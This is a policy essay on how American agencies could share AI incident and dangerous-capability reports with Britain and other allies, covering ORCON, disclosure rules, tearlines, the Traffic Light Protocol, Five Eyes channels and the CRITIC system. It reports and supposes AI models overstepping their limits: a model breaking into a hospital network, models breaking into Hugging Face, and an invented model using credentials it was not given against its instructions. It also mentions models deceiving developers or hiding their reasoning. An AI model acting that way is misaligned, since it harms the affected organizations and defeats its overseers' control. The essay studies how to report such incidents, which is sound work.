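An ORCON marking could delay an ally's response to a report. American recipients need the originating agency's permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action on ORCON information, and an ally would normally have to accept a similar limit. A British official who learned from such a report that power stations were vulnerable could have to ask Washington before warning them. The guidance specifically permits ORCON on cybersecurity vulnerability assessments, so a report on a model's hacking ability is likely to be considered for the marking.

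Agencies are supposed to choose the least restrictive marking that will do. If they leave off the foreign release marking, others must treat the document as RELIDO, so someone still has to approve its release.

### The disclosure officer's decision

That person is a foreign disclosure and release officer, who must be a government employee. A senior official in the agency has delegated to the officer the power to approve or refuse. "Disclosure" means showing or telling an ally something, and "release" means handing over a copy.

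ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (guidance 403-1) sets out the tests for sharing intelligence with allies. Sharing must fit American foreign policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as information in return, support for an alliance or help with its own intelligence work. The ally's need is not enough by itself, though an officer could usually describe protecting an ally's power stations as support for the alliance.

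The officer must also expect the recipient to protect the intelligence about as well as the United States would, to use it only for the stated purpose, and not to share it with anyone else without permission. GCHQ has decades of practice at this, but a new AI security institute might first need an assessment of its people and buildings.

Officers need another government's consent to release intelligence it supplied, and they may release grand jury material only under Justice Department guidelines. They may release nonpublic intelligence about a "US person" only if the rules protecting Americans allow it. Under those rules a US person can be a company, so OpenAI and Anthropic both count, and a report about a developer's unreleased model is nonpublic information about that developer. The rules allow sharing with that person's consent, so an agency that expects to share a company's report with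 allies should ask for consent when the company first submits it.

Directive 403 gives the originating agency seven working days to answer a routine request. A refusal must include written reasons, and the requesting agency can propose different wording. If the agencies still disagree, the director of national intelligence decides. Seven working days is reasonable for a study of a foreign model, but slow for a report of a hacking ability that other developers' models may soon share.

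### Cases that need the director's approval

Agencies have standing arrangements with particular countries that list the topics and classification levels they may share. Under ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release* (guidance 403-2), a report that fits an existing arrangement generally needs no further approval.

Adding a topic or country counts as a significant expansion. The director must approve it after the CIA, the State Department and the relevant intelligence committees have given their views. The agency asking for the change has to specify the benefit, the limits on what it would share, the risks, the recipients and the effect on privacy. The head of the agency can approve smaller changes after giving the others five business days to object.

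Officers could disagree about whether a dangerous AI capability is a new topic. The NSA and GCHQ must already have arrangements for software vulnerabilities, and one officer might treat a model's ability to find them as part of the same subject, while another might see a report on an American company's unreleased product as a different one. The arrangements are secret, so outsiders cannot check which view they support. The Federation of American Scientists has called relationships between intelligence services one of the least publicly documented areas of American intelligence policy.

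Guidance 403-2 also lets the director authorize sharing in response to a particular event, at the request of the National Security Council or other policymakers. The usual consultation can wait if the event is urgent. This may be the best route for the first serious AI incident, since nobody needs to have foreseen the topic. Jay Clayton, who is the director and chairs the task force, could instead approve AI incidents in advance as a standing topic for the Five Eyes.

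ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* provides a faster exception for imminent threats to life or the defense of the homeland. It lets the head of an agency override the markings and share the information with a foreign government that would not normally qualify to receive it. The examples include threats to a friendly country's critical infrastructure, although the exception is generally meant for events expected within 24 hours. It would cover a model preparing to attack a British power station tonight, but not a model that is only capable of such an attack, even if copies were due to go on sale next week.

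The recipient's rank and role also matter. ODNI requires extra consultation, including with the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, before officers release intelligence to senior foreign officials. Directive 403 defines senior foreign officials as those in policy jobs at about assistant secretary rank or above, and excludes senior intelligence officials. So it would be easier to brief the director of GCHQ than the minister responsible for the AI Security Institute.

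### Where a dangerous capability report would stall

The report on industrial control systems should pass the basic tests, because the NSA can classify its own assessment, Britain can protect it, and both countries may use the same equipment. If the existing arrangement on vulnerabilities covers the report, an officer could mark it REL TO USA, GBR within days.

The report would most likely stall over whether the arrangement covers AI models, which are a new topic, or over how much detail to share. An officer who is unsure about coverage has little to gain from guessing, and the alternative is to send the director a request with comments from several agencies. The developer may also object to sending abroad the exact steps that made the model attack. The probable compromise is to report that the model can do this, but remove the method or mark it ORCON. British officials would then know they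 had a problem but would need more information from Washington to find out which plants to fix.

### Where a misbehavior report would stall

A misbehavior report could stall much earlier, because officials might never turn it into intelligence. Suppose an American developer's model breaks into a British hospital's network during a test and copies some files. The company tells the NSA, the hospital recovers, and nothing about the event reveals a secret method. Officials may then have no grounds to classify the report. Directive 403 would not block its release, but no disclosure officer would have a reason to handle it either, so someone would have to decide to tell the British government.

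If the NSA produced a classified intelligence report, three of the rules in guidance 403-1 could slow its release to allies. The developer is a US person, so the agency would need its consent or another legal basis for including it. If the FBI had opened an investigation and sharing the report could jeopardize it, the director would have to approve. An agency also generally needs the director's approval to give a country intelligence about itself, unless that country helped obtain the intelligence, asked for it or agreed. This rule presumably exists to avoid revealing that the United States has been watching its allies. Read literally, it also covers a report on weaknesses in a British hospital's network, even though Britain is the country that most needs that report.

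Each of these problems has a remedy, but it works only if someone arranges it before the incident. The company can consent, officials can consult the FBI early, and Britain can ask in advance for any report of an American model affecting British systems.

### Does classification block sharing or make it possible?

Critics of over-classification have a good deal of evidence from outside AI. One example is a 2006 NSA document, marked for release to all of the Five Eyes, which the Intercept published as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018). It attributes a 75% increase in the distribution of counterterrorism reporting to an effort to avoid the ORCON marking. The figure comes from the staff responsible for reporting policy and measures how widely reports were distributed, not whether anyone used them, but it still suggests that much of the earlier restriction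 had been a choice.

Overclassification also weakens protection for real secrets. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) cites a government commission's 1997 warning that excessive secrecy makes classification less meaningful and undermines respect for security procedures. The paper puts the cost of protecting classified information at more than $16 billion in 2015. The Pentagon's volume of classified material was still growing in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

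Secrecy about AI incidents often shuts out people who could help. Most engineers who run power stations lack security clearances, as do many AI researchers. The National Intelligence University (2024) argued that declassifying timely intelligence helps companies deal with cyber threats and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The 2009 order provides penalties for officials who knowingly or negligently classify too much, but Byman's interviews suggest that officials are far more afraid of the penalties for sharing too much.

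Defenders of classification reply that senders would share less without it. Directive 710 reasonably describes markings as something that enables sharing. An American officer can send GCHQ a working attack because both sides know who may read it, where it must be kept and what happens if someone leaks it. A developer may also hand over more if it trusts the government to keep the material secret. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that indiscriminate declassification could expose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed.

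That reply is convincing for instructions that would let a reader repeat an attack, but much weaker for the fact that an incident happened, the model version involved or the general type of equipment at risk. The 2009 order requires officials to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate at a lower classification level or unclassified. If the NSA did this with the report on industrial control systems, a British engineer without a clearance could check the affected equipment while cleared testers at GCHQ worked through the attack.

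## Removing sensitive details before a report is shared

If American officials will not release the whole report on industrial control systems to Britain, they can write a version without the details that worry them. Intelligence agencies have long done this, mostly to hide informants and intercepted messages. It can be harder to do with an AI incident report, because the finding itself can be the dangerous part.

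### How an agency writes a tearline

A tearline is a sanitized part of an intelligence report, which staff could once tear off the page and hand to someone with a lower clearance. The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which ODNI issued in 2012. A tearline gives the substance of the full report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. It has looser limits on who may receive it and, when possible, a lower classification.

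The agency that produces a report also writes its tearline. The agency must include one whenever the report contains threat information and carries the ORCON marking, so an ORCON report from the NSA on the industrial control systems would normally have one. Exempt reports include National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief, finished analyses that combine all kinds of sources, and periodic digests. If the NSA's finding appeared only in one of those, nobody would have to write a tearline unless someone asked.

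An American intelligence agency that wants a tearline asks a designated contact at the agency that wrote the report. The requesting agency explains who will read the tearline and why, and it may suggest wording, subject to the originating agency's approval. The procedure is for American agencies, so GCHQ would probably have to persuade one of them to ask on its behalf.

Routine requests generally require a response within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 24 hours. A refusal must include a justification. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and if the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the director of national intelligence.

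The 24-hour deadline applies only to imminent or immediate threats to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. Under a literal reading, a threat to British power stations alone would get the seven-day deadline. A disclosure officer must also approve a tearline before it goes to Britain, but only if it is still classified.

Agencies may leave eight categories of information out of a tearline:

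- details that identify a source, and related operational information
- counterintelligence information
- information that a foreign government supplied with specific restrictions
- covert action information
- information from sensitive liaison sources
- sensitive compartmented information, which only people with special approval may read
- information that a court order bars from distribution
- anything an agency head exempts with the director's prior agreement

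The NSA keeps much of its signals intelligence in compartments, so it could leave a lot out of a tearline about a foreign country's model. The exclusion for liaison sources could also keep one ally's information from the others. For example, if a partner service had privately told the NSA what a Chinese model could do, the NSA could omit that from the version it shares with the rest of NATO.

None of the eight specifically covers instructions for making a model do something dangerous. A developer's test method is not an intelligence source and was not obtained by spying. The NSA could keep the method out of an unclassified tearline by classifying it, or the agency's head could seek an exemption. But the directive does not help an analyst decide how much of a dangerous finding to remove.

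### Writing for the widest useful readership

Directive 209 calls for tearlines written for the broadest readership that law and policy allow. Directive 208 applies a similar idea to the whole report. Its first version, ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), told analysts to plan for reuse from the start, for example by putting sensitive material in separate paragraphs. The current version, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), ranks five principles, starting with knowing who the readers are, what they need and what classification they can handle. It also says agencies should prioritize sharing with Five Eyes and NATO partners when appropriate.

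Analysts should also use the least classified source when several support a point equally well. This could help with AI incidents, because developers publish a lot about their own models. If a company's website describes the same misbehavior that the NSA saw in a classified test, the analyst can cite the website and may not need to mention the test.

Both directives require the sanitized version to agree with the original. Directive 208 extends this to confidence levels and expressions of probability, so an analyst who removes a secret reason for doubt may not also change "possibly" to "probably".

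Readers also need to know how far to trust a report, which is hard to judge if the source is secret. The 2008 directive suggested a numerical scale or a broad statement about credibility. For some unevaluated threats inside the United States, Directive 209 requires unclassified tearlines that label the source's credibility, for example as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". An AI incident report can usually be more specific, stating whether the developer or a government ran the test, how many times they ran it and whether anyone else has repeated the result. These details would be of little use to an attacker.

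### How cyber agencies share warnings

Cyber agencies can remove sensitive details more easily because much of what they share is useful without its source. They often share technical indicators, which are traces of an attack, such as the network address an attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A hospital can search its computers for that fingerprint without knowing whether the warning came from a bank or a spy.

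*Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (ODNI, DHS, DoD and DOJ, 2016) sets out procedures for US agencies. It encourages them to declassify, sanitize or use tearlines so that warnings about cyber threats are shared as widely as possible, although the originating agency still decides what to declassify. The 2015 law behind these procedures has been temporarily extended until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

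Under one program in the procedures, the Department of Homeland Security gives indicators based on classified information to approved security providers, which use them to defend customers who never see that information. Governments could similarly give a cloud company the signs of a dangerous use of a model, so that the company could block it without telling its customers what to look for.

CISA, the American cyber agency, also protects the companies that send it reports. Its *Information Sharing and Awareness*, archived in 2020, describes analysts removing proprietary information from companies' reports before sharing them. CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works* explains that the agency's automated exchange hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it. At first, recipients could not tell which reports came from the same sender. CISA later gave each sender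 a permanent alias, so recipients could learn whose warnings tended to be useful.

An alias would protect an AI company less well than it protects a company in the automated exchange, which has many participants. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so readers could probably guess from a report's date and subject which one had sent it.

Defenders mark sensitive but unclassified warnings using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how widely recipients may share them. The definitions in this table come from *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The AI examples are hypothetical.

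| Label | Who may read the warning | AI information it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The exact conditions of a test, for one allied tester |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization | The name of an unreleased model and its developer |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know | The make of controller at risk, for plant operators |
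| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A pattern of misbehavior that other developers should look for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice on using AI agents safely |

Recipients who want to share a report more widely than its Traffic Light Protocol label allows have to ask the source. The labels are not legally binding, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), so they depend on trust. A developer worried about leaks may prefer classification because leaking classified information can bring legal penalties.

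But the labels make it easier to act on a warning. A national cyber agency's clients include the organizations it is responsible for protecting, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could send an AMBER warning to the power stations that need it. CISA tells agency staff that even under AMBER+STRICT, they may use the information to protect outside organizations as long as they do not share the document. Under an ORCON marking, they might have to ask permission first.

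If the sender of an AI report marked GREEN doesn't define the "community", recipients should assume it means cybersecurity professionals. The people who test models for dangerous biological knowledge might then never see the warning, so the sender should explicitly include them in the definition.

### What an AI report has to hide

An intelligence service can often warn an airport of a bomb plot without revealing which informant reported it. The warning might still expose the informant if very few people knew of the plan, but no one would learn from it how to build the bomb.

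When a report describes a dangerous capability, the source may be a well-known company, and the most sensitive part is what the company found. A working attack is the obvious thing to remove, and the test method may have to be removed too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could also point hostile groups or competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. A report can do this even if it contains no instructions.

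Trade secrets are sensitive because competitors may learn from an unreleased model's results what a company is about to sell. Thurnherr argues that if institutes share too much, companies may withhold information they are not legally required to provide. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the related concern that companies may not want sensitive model data moving freely between jurisdictions. Much of this sensitivity disappears when the model goes on sale, so Thurnherr considers pre-release results less risky to share after release. A government could send allies a short version of a report immediately and a fuller one on release day. The attack and the method used to elicit it would still need protection.

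Deciding whether to name the company is harder. A developer may want to remain anonymous, and American privacy rules may require its consent before an intelligence agency names it abroad. But once a model is in use, allies can use its name to identify which systems to check. Anonymity makes more sense for a model that nobody outside the company can run.

A public warning from December 2026 shows how much detail a government can remove. The NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, but the agencies did not identify the encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that separate NSA guidance told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. The guidance did not state that anyone had broken them. Operators could follow this advice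 and speed up their move to newer encryption without knowing what the AI had found.

The omissions also made it unclear whether the warning referred to research on a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The day after the warning, a British official told journalists that it did not (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If he could safely say so in public, the original warning could probably have included that.

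Developers can be much more open when no one is at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described how a model found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

### An invented example in three versions

In an invented example, an unreleased model used credentials that nobody had given it in 3 of 400 test runs. The developer sent the NSA a report, and the NSA classified its own copy because an annex shows how to reproduce the behavior.

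The full report is Secret and NOFORN:

> [Developer] ran [model and version] 400 times on a maintenance task in a closed test network. In 3 runs, the model entered a restricted area using credentials nobody had given it, although its instructions forbade this. It did not reach any outside system. The developer attributes the behavior to a fault in training, but with low confidence. The NSA has not repeated the test. The annex contains the task, instructions, settings and records of the 3 runs.

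With this version of the report and access to the model, a tester could repeat the experiment and check the developer's explanation against the records. The tester could also try the same task on other companies' models.

The allied version is Secret and releasable to the Five Eyes. The developer has agreed to let the NSA name it:

> [Developer] found that in 3 of 400 runs of a maintenance task, an unreleased model used credentials nobody had given it. Its instructions forbade this. The test network was closed, and the model did not reach any outside system. The developer has low confidence in its explanation of the cause. The NSA has not repeated the test.

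British officials could ask the developer when it plans to release the model, and could postpone using it on government networks. The UK AI Security Institute could design its own test, using the count to work out how many runs it needs. If the true rate is 3 in 400, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − 3/400)^100, or about 47%, in 100 runs and about 5% in 400 runs. A British team that knew only that the model "sometimes" did this might try 50 runs, see nothing and wrongly conclude that the Americans were mistaken.

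Even the count is only a rough guide to how often the behavior occurs, which is a reason to report the raw numbers. Three cases in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.2% (95% confidence interval), and a different task could produce a different rate.

The unclassified version is TLP:GREEN, with a note defining the community as AI developers, AI testers and cyber defenders:

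> In fewer than 1% of runs in one test, an advanced AI model used credentials that nobody had given it, against its instructions. It did not reach any outside system. Organizations that use AI agents should give each agent its own limited account, keep other credentials out of its reach and watch for unexpected logins.

A power company's security staff could follow this advice the same day, but they could not tell which model was involved or whether they used another product from the same developer. A good security team would already be taking most of these precautions, so the warning mainly gives them a reason to check.

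All three versions agree, as the directives require. The warning "An AI model is stealing passwords" would be more memorable, but it would overstate what happened. "AI models may behave unexpectedly" would be safe to publish but too vague to be useful.

### Which kinds of report are still useful after sanitization

Reports of misuse by a hostile group lose the least usefulness when sensitive details are removed. The group's accounts, network addresses and techniques are much like the indicators that cyber agencies already exchange. Allies can search for them without seeing other users' data or learning how an intelligence agency identified the group.

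Intelligence about a foreign country's model is also easy to sanitize, because the existing rules were designed to protect secret sources. An ally can prepare for what the model can do without knowing who provided the information. But if only a few people in a foreign laboratory have seen a result, repeating it could expose the source.

After someone steals a model, allies need to know which model it was and what it can do. They don't need to know how the thieves got in, unless the same weakness might exist at one of their own companies. Thurnherr considers detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers too sensitive for a broad network of institutes, because they could help other thieves. He suggests that less detailed reports might be shareable.

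A misbehavior report is still useful if it includes the model's version, its permissions, what it did and how often. It can usually omit the weakness in a victim's system, as long as the victim gets the details. It can also omit a company's admissions about its own response. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An ally checking its own systems for the same models wouldn't need that admission, though anyone planning a faster response would want it.

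Reports of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to sanitize. A report that omits the AI's method of attack is useful only if the recipient can defend against the attack without knowing how it works. Organizations can replace old encryption without knowing how an AI would break it. Plant operators can disconnect a vulnerable controller from the internet if they know its make, but the manufacturer probably needs the attack itself to repair the flaw.

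If there is no defense against a threat, a public warning may help attackers more than anyone else. Hospitals could do little with a notice that a model can now help design a particular biological weapon, with the details removed, but it might give a terrorist a reason to try. A classified version could still be worth sending to a few allied officials, who could press the developer to add safeguards before releasing the model.

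## Which networks could carry a report, how fast, and who may pass it on

Once American officials approve a version of an AI incident report for Britain, they have to choose how to send it. The allies already run several networks with overlapping members but different readers. A warning about industrial control systems could reach a signals analyst within minutes but take days to reach anyone who runs a power station.

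### The candidate networks

The five signals-intelligence agencies are the most closely connected. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) includes an October 1956 redraft that NSA and GCHQ representatives had informally agreed to. It would have the two agencies keep exclusive communication lines between them and hand over material continuously, without waiting for a request. The current text is secret. A highly classified network called Stone Ghost reportedly carries much of what the five countries share today.

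The cyber agencies of the same countries work together more openly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), for example, calls itself the government's technical and operational authority for cyber security and addresses its warnings to organizations across Canada. Because it is part of Canada's signals agency, it can receive secret warnings as well as issue public ones.

The Five Country Ministerial brings together the ministers for home affairs, the interior and security. It is a meeting, so it has no staff on duty around the clock to receive an alert. But the ministers can order their departments to set up a channel, which agencies may hesitate to do on their own.

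NATO allies exchange intelligence on a classified network called BICES. NATO also has a separate Malware Information Sharing Platform for cyber defenders, which lets members share the technical features of malicious software without describing the attack in which they found it. Bilateral liaison between intelligence services can carry almost anything both services want to exchange.

| Network | Members | Main purpose | Usual classification | Likely first reader |
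|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals-intelligence channels | The five signals agencies | Foreign communications and codebreaking | Often Top Secret | An intelligence analyst |
| Cyber agencies | Six agencies in the same five countries | Defending computer systems | Anything from public to Top Secret | A cyber defender |
| Five Country Ministerial | Home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five | Policy on hostile states, terrorism, crime and AI | Public communiqués after private talks | A minister or policy official |
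| NATO intelligence network | NATO's 32 members | Military and political threats | Often Secret | A military or national intelligence officer |
| NATO malware platform | Cyber defenders in NATO countries | Technical details of malicious software | Low enough for defenders to use the data | A network defender |
| Bilateral liaison | Two services | Whatever both agree to exchange | Any level | A counterpart the sender already knows |

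None of these readers is an AI tester, so every network would need a recipient who knew the report mattered to the UK AI Security Institute and had permission to send it there.

### Does any of them cover a misbehaving model?

The UKUSA agreement covers only foreign communications, which would exclude most AI incident reports. The 1956 text does not count the United States or the Commonwealth as foreign, so it would not cover tests by American or British developers. It would cover an intercepted email in which a Chinese engineer describes a model's behavior.

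For codebreaking, the agreement also covers methods. The partners exchange their techniques for breaking foreign codes. Either may withhold a technique if its "special interests" require, but it must notify the other and describe the technique well enough to convey its significance. Suppose the NSA learned a new technique from a company's model and began using it on foreign messages. Under the 1956 terms, GCHQ would be entitled to know at least that the technique existed and roughly how important it was. This rule would be useful for dangerous capabilities in general, but the agreement applies it only to signals intelligence.

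On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about frontier models, which the NSA published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Six people signed it, because the United States has two agencies in the group, the NSA and CISA. They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defense, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". AI was already shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.

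The agencies then advised company boards to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that none of this advice was new. They described their partnership as "deep and transparent" and their sharing of threat information as critical to their collective security, but they announced no channel for AI incident reports and did not ask developers to send any.

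The danger the statement describes comes from people who use AI to attack. That emphasis was reasonable in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the time the ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, OpenAI's disclosure and the UK AI Security Institute's report on its test of Claude Mythos 5 were both public.

The ministers' communiqué nonetheless describes the danger in the same way. The text on the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) page describes the risks to national security as those that arise when "malicious actors" use AI. It also mentions terrorists who use AI for propaganda and planning attacks, and criminals who use it for fraud. A model that breaks into a hospital's computer systems on its own initiative does not obviously belong in any of these groups.

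Three other passages are more promising. The ministers committed to working with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models", which might let governments find dangerous capabilities themselves. They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny. They also compared lessons from their national tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an invented emergency. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) page lists AI and national security among the meeting's five priorities.

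The passage on characteristics comes closest to a mandate. If one of them were a tendency to work around restrictions, the five governments would have a reason to tell one another when they saw it. But the communiqué does not list the characteristics, make anyone responsible for reporting them, or announce an incident-reporting channel. The exercises could easily expose that gap. Officials who had to pass an imaginary report from a developer in San Francisco to a power company in Wales would soon find out which contacts they lacked.

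NATO's malware platform suits only part of an AI incident report. After a model broke into a computer system, defenders could use the platform to share the network addresses the model had used and the flaw it had exploited. They could also add the model's version and permissions, because the platform's software is open source and lets users define new types of record. But a report that a model deceived its developer in a laboratory would be of little use to a cyber defender who searches for malicious files.

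So the published mandates do not cover misbehavior as such. The cyber agencies can reasonably treat a model's intrusion into a computer system as within their remit, whoever or whatever caused it, and they could have handled the Hugging Face case without new instructions. They are poorly suited to handling a model that helps with a biological weapon, and even less suited to one that hides its reasoning from its developer. Bilateral liaison is the most likely route for those cases, mainly because it has no fixed list of subjects, but it depends on one official thinking to call another.

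### How fast an urgent warning can travel

The United States has had a dedicated system for its most urgent intelligence, known as CRITIC, since the Eisenhower administration. The CIA's *Notes on Critic System* traces it to an autumn 1957 study of reporting on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and on certain Soviet military activity. The study found that staff had treated many critically important items as routine, and that these often took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. Messages of the kind that CRITIC later carried took nine and a half hours on average.

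A committee proposed that such a message should arrive within ten minutes of being recognized as critical, and President Eisenhower accepted this in August 1958. The NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President* calls the recommendation bold because no existing communications system could meet the deadline. The NSA had to build a new one. Five years earlier, even the fastest handling of the most critical information had taken five or six hours from interception.

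Its designers had a Soviet attack in mind. A draft National Security Council directive of July 1958 asked for the fastest possible transmission of critical intelligence, "particularly that related to early warning of Soviet attack". A later CIA glossary uses a broader test, which covers information about any situation that may need the president's immediate attention. A model that was taking over power stations would meet that test, but one that used stray credentials in 3 of 400 test runs would not.

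In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting the system for dangerous AI capabilities. She imagines that the US government has brought the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, into one project under its control. The project's technical teams would be the first to notice a new danger. They would need an emergency line as well as scheduled reports, which would reach the project's leaders too late if an ability appeared unexpectedly.

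The most detailed public account of how CRITIC works dates from 1979, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it may be out of date. Any government official could then write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. An automated system delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. In the adapted version, government contractors could also write messages, the NSA might run the system, and everyone would practice with regular drills.

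The proposal does not include Britain among the recipients. It would speed up a warning inside the US government, and staff of a government project would write that warning. An engineer at a private developer would first have to find an official willing to write the message.

Adding GCHQ to the list of recipients would be technically easy, since the two agencies have had direct lines for decades. Getting permission to share the report is slower. CRITIC saved about eight and a half hours per message, but an agency can take seven working days to process a routine release request. If an AI warning for London had to wait for that process, delivering it in ten minutes would make almost no difference.

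CRITIC's clock also starts only when someone recognizes a message as critical. No network could have shortened the weeks before Anthropic noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The 1957 study had found a similar problem. The government already had the information, but staff had not seen its importance. Part of the solution was to write down what counted as critical. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a list of specific capabilities that teams must report, tests to detect them, and a reporting threshold well below the point at which the project would have to stop work.

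An allied version would need the same list, agreed by both governments, with advance approval to release anything on it. Sharing a report with Britain would then already be approved, and officials would only have to decide whether a model met the description, which testers can settle.

### Originator control

A report that reaches GCHQ quickly may go no further, because a recipient needs the originator's consent to pass it on. The ORCON marking is one American form of this rule. Officials also call it the control principle or the third-party rule when it applies between governments.

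The 1956 UKUSA text limits signals intelligence dealings with third parties, meaning all individuals and authorities outside the United States and the Commonwealth. Before taking any action with a third party, each side must seek the other's agreement and wait until both think the action advisable. It must then share the results with the other side. For example, GCHQ would need American agreement before telling the French about an American intercept, and would then have to tell the Americans what resulted.

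Another agreement, from 1961, covers classified information in general. The State Department released it after a lawsuit, and Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes its terms. The recipient may not release information to a third government without approval, must protect it about as well as the sender does, and may use it only for the purpose given. The recipient must also respect private rights in the information, including trade secrets. This last condition matters more for an AI developer's report than for most intelligence because the report would interest the company's competitors.

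There are good reasons for the rule. Privacy International, a campaign group that mostly criticizes it, gives the example of Maher Arar. Inaccurate intelligence about him from Canadian authorities reached the US government, which held him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A sender that keeps control of a report can withhold it from people who might misuse it, and can correct it if it turns out to be wrong. An early AI incident report may well be wrong, because developers often write these reports before anybody has repeated the result.

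### The Binyam Mohamed case

The best-known public test of originator control took place in the English courts. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in the American detention camp at Guantanamo Bay and faced a possible death sentence. He said the evidence against him came from torture. In 2008 he asked the High Court in London to make the British government give his lawyers what it knew about his detention. The lawyers had American security clearances, and he was not asking for anything to be made public.

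Some of the documents had come from US intelligence. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, objected to their disclosure under the control principle, and certified that the Americans would share less openly if they lost confidence in British secrecy. The court also left seven paragraphs out of its published judgment at his request. They summarized American reports of how Mohamed's captors had treated him.

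The court never had to rule on the documents, because the US government gave them to Mohamed's lawyers, with some redactions, in an American case. The remaining issue was whether to publish the seven paragraphs, and all three judges upheld the decision to publish them, according to the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010) summary.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Justice and Security Bill* report shows that English judges did little to override American control. Two of the three judges agreed to publication only because an American court had already found that Mohamed's account was true and that the treatment was torture, so the facts were no longer confidential. The paragraphs described sleep deprivation, shackling, threats, and his captors' use of his fear of "disappearing", but did not identify any agent, facility or secret method. The committee knew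 of no case in which a court had ordered the disclosure of intelligence secrets against a minister's wishes.

The lord chief justice also pointed out that the control principle is not a rule of English law. It is the understanding on which the services share intelligence, and its force comes from how the sender might respond to a breach. *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (Global Issues, 2010) reports that the White House was "deeply disappointed" by the ruling, although another official there said it would not lead to a broad review of intelligence cooperation with Britain.

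The worry continued after the ruling. Parliament's intelligence committee first welcomed the judgment for recognizing the control principle. A year later, partly because of opinions from the United States, it said the judgment had breached that principle. The Constitution Committee found the second view hard to reconcile with the first, or with what the judges had written. Parliament then passed the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, which restricts the power of courts to order this kind of disclosure. It changed the law largely to reassure allies about a risk that the Constitution Committee did not consider credible.

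For AI incident reports, the case suggests that a British agency will defend American control even over facts that seem harmless, to protect future reports as well as the current one, but that facts lose this protection once they are public. A developer's blog post has less authority than an American court's finding, but British officials can discuss its contents freely.

### A warning that stays with the wrong agency

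Suppose the developer has published nothing, and the NSA has sent GCHQ a classified warning about the model that can take over industrial control systems. Three groups outside the two agencies could use the warning: the testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a regulator with power over the plants, and the company that makes the controllers.

The institute has the best claim to receive the warning. It belongs to the British government, so it is neither a third government under the 1961 agreement nor a third party under the 1956 text. The 1956 text left decisions about British recipients to a British board working within joint rules. An ORCON marking would still oblige GCHQ to ask the originator first. GCHQ might also have to ask if the institute's use differed from the purpose of the original exchange. If the NSA sent the warning to help GCHQ defend government networks, using it to design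 tests of an American company's product is arguably a different purpose.

A regulator is in a worse position. According to Privacy International, governments have interpreted the third-party rule as covering their own intelligence oversight bodies, even though the 1961 wording mentions only a third government. It is not public whether they would treat an energy or AI regulator the same way, but a cautious agency has good reason to, because a regulator gives reasons for its orders and a company could challenge an order in court and demand to see the evidence.

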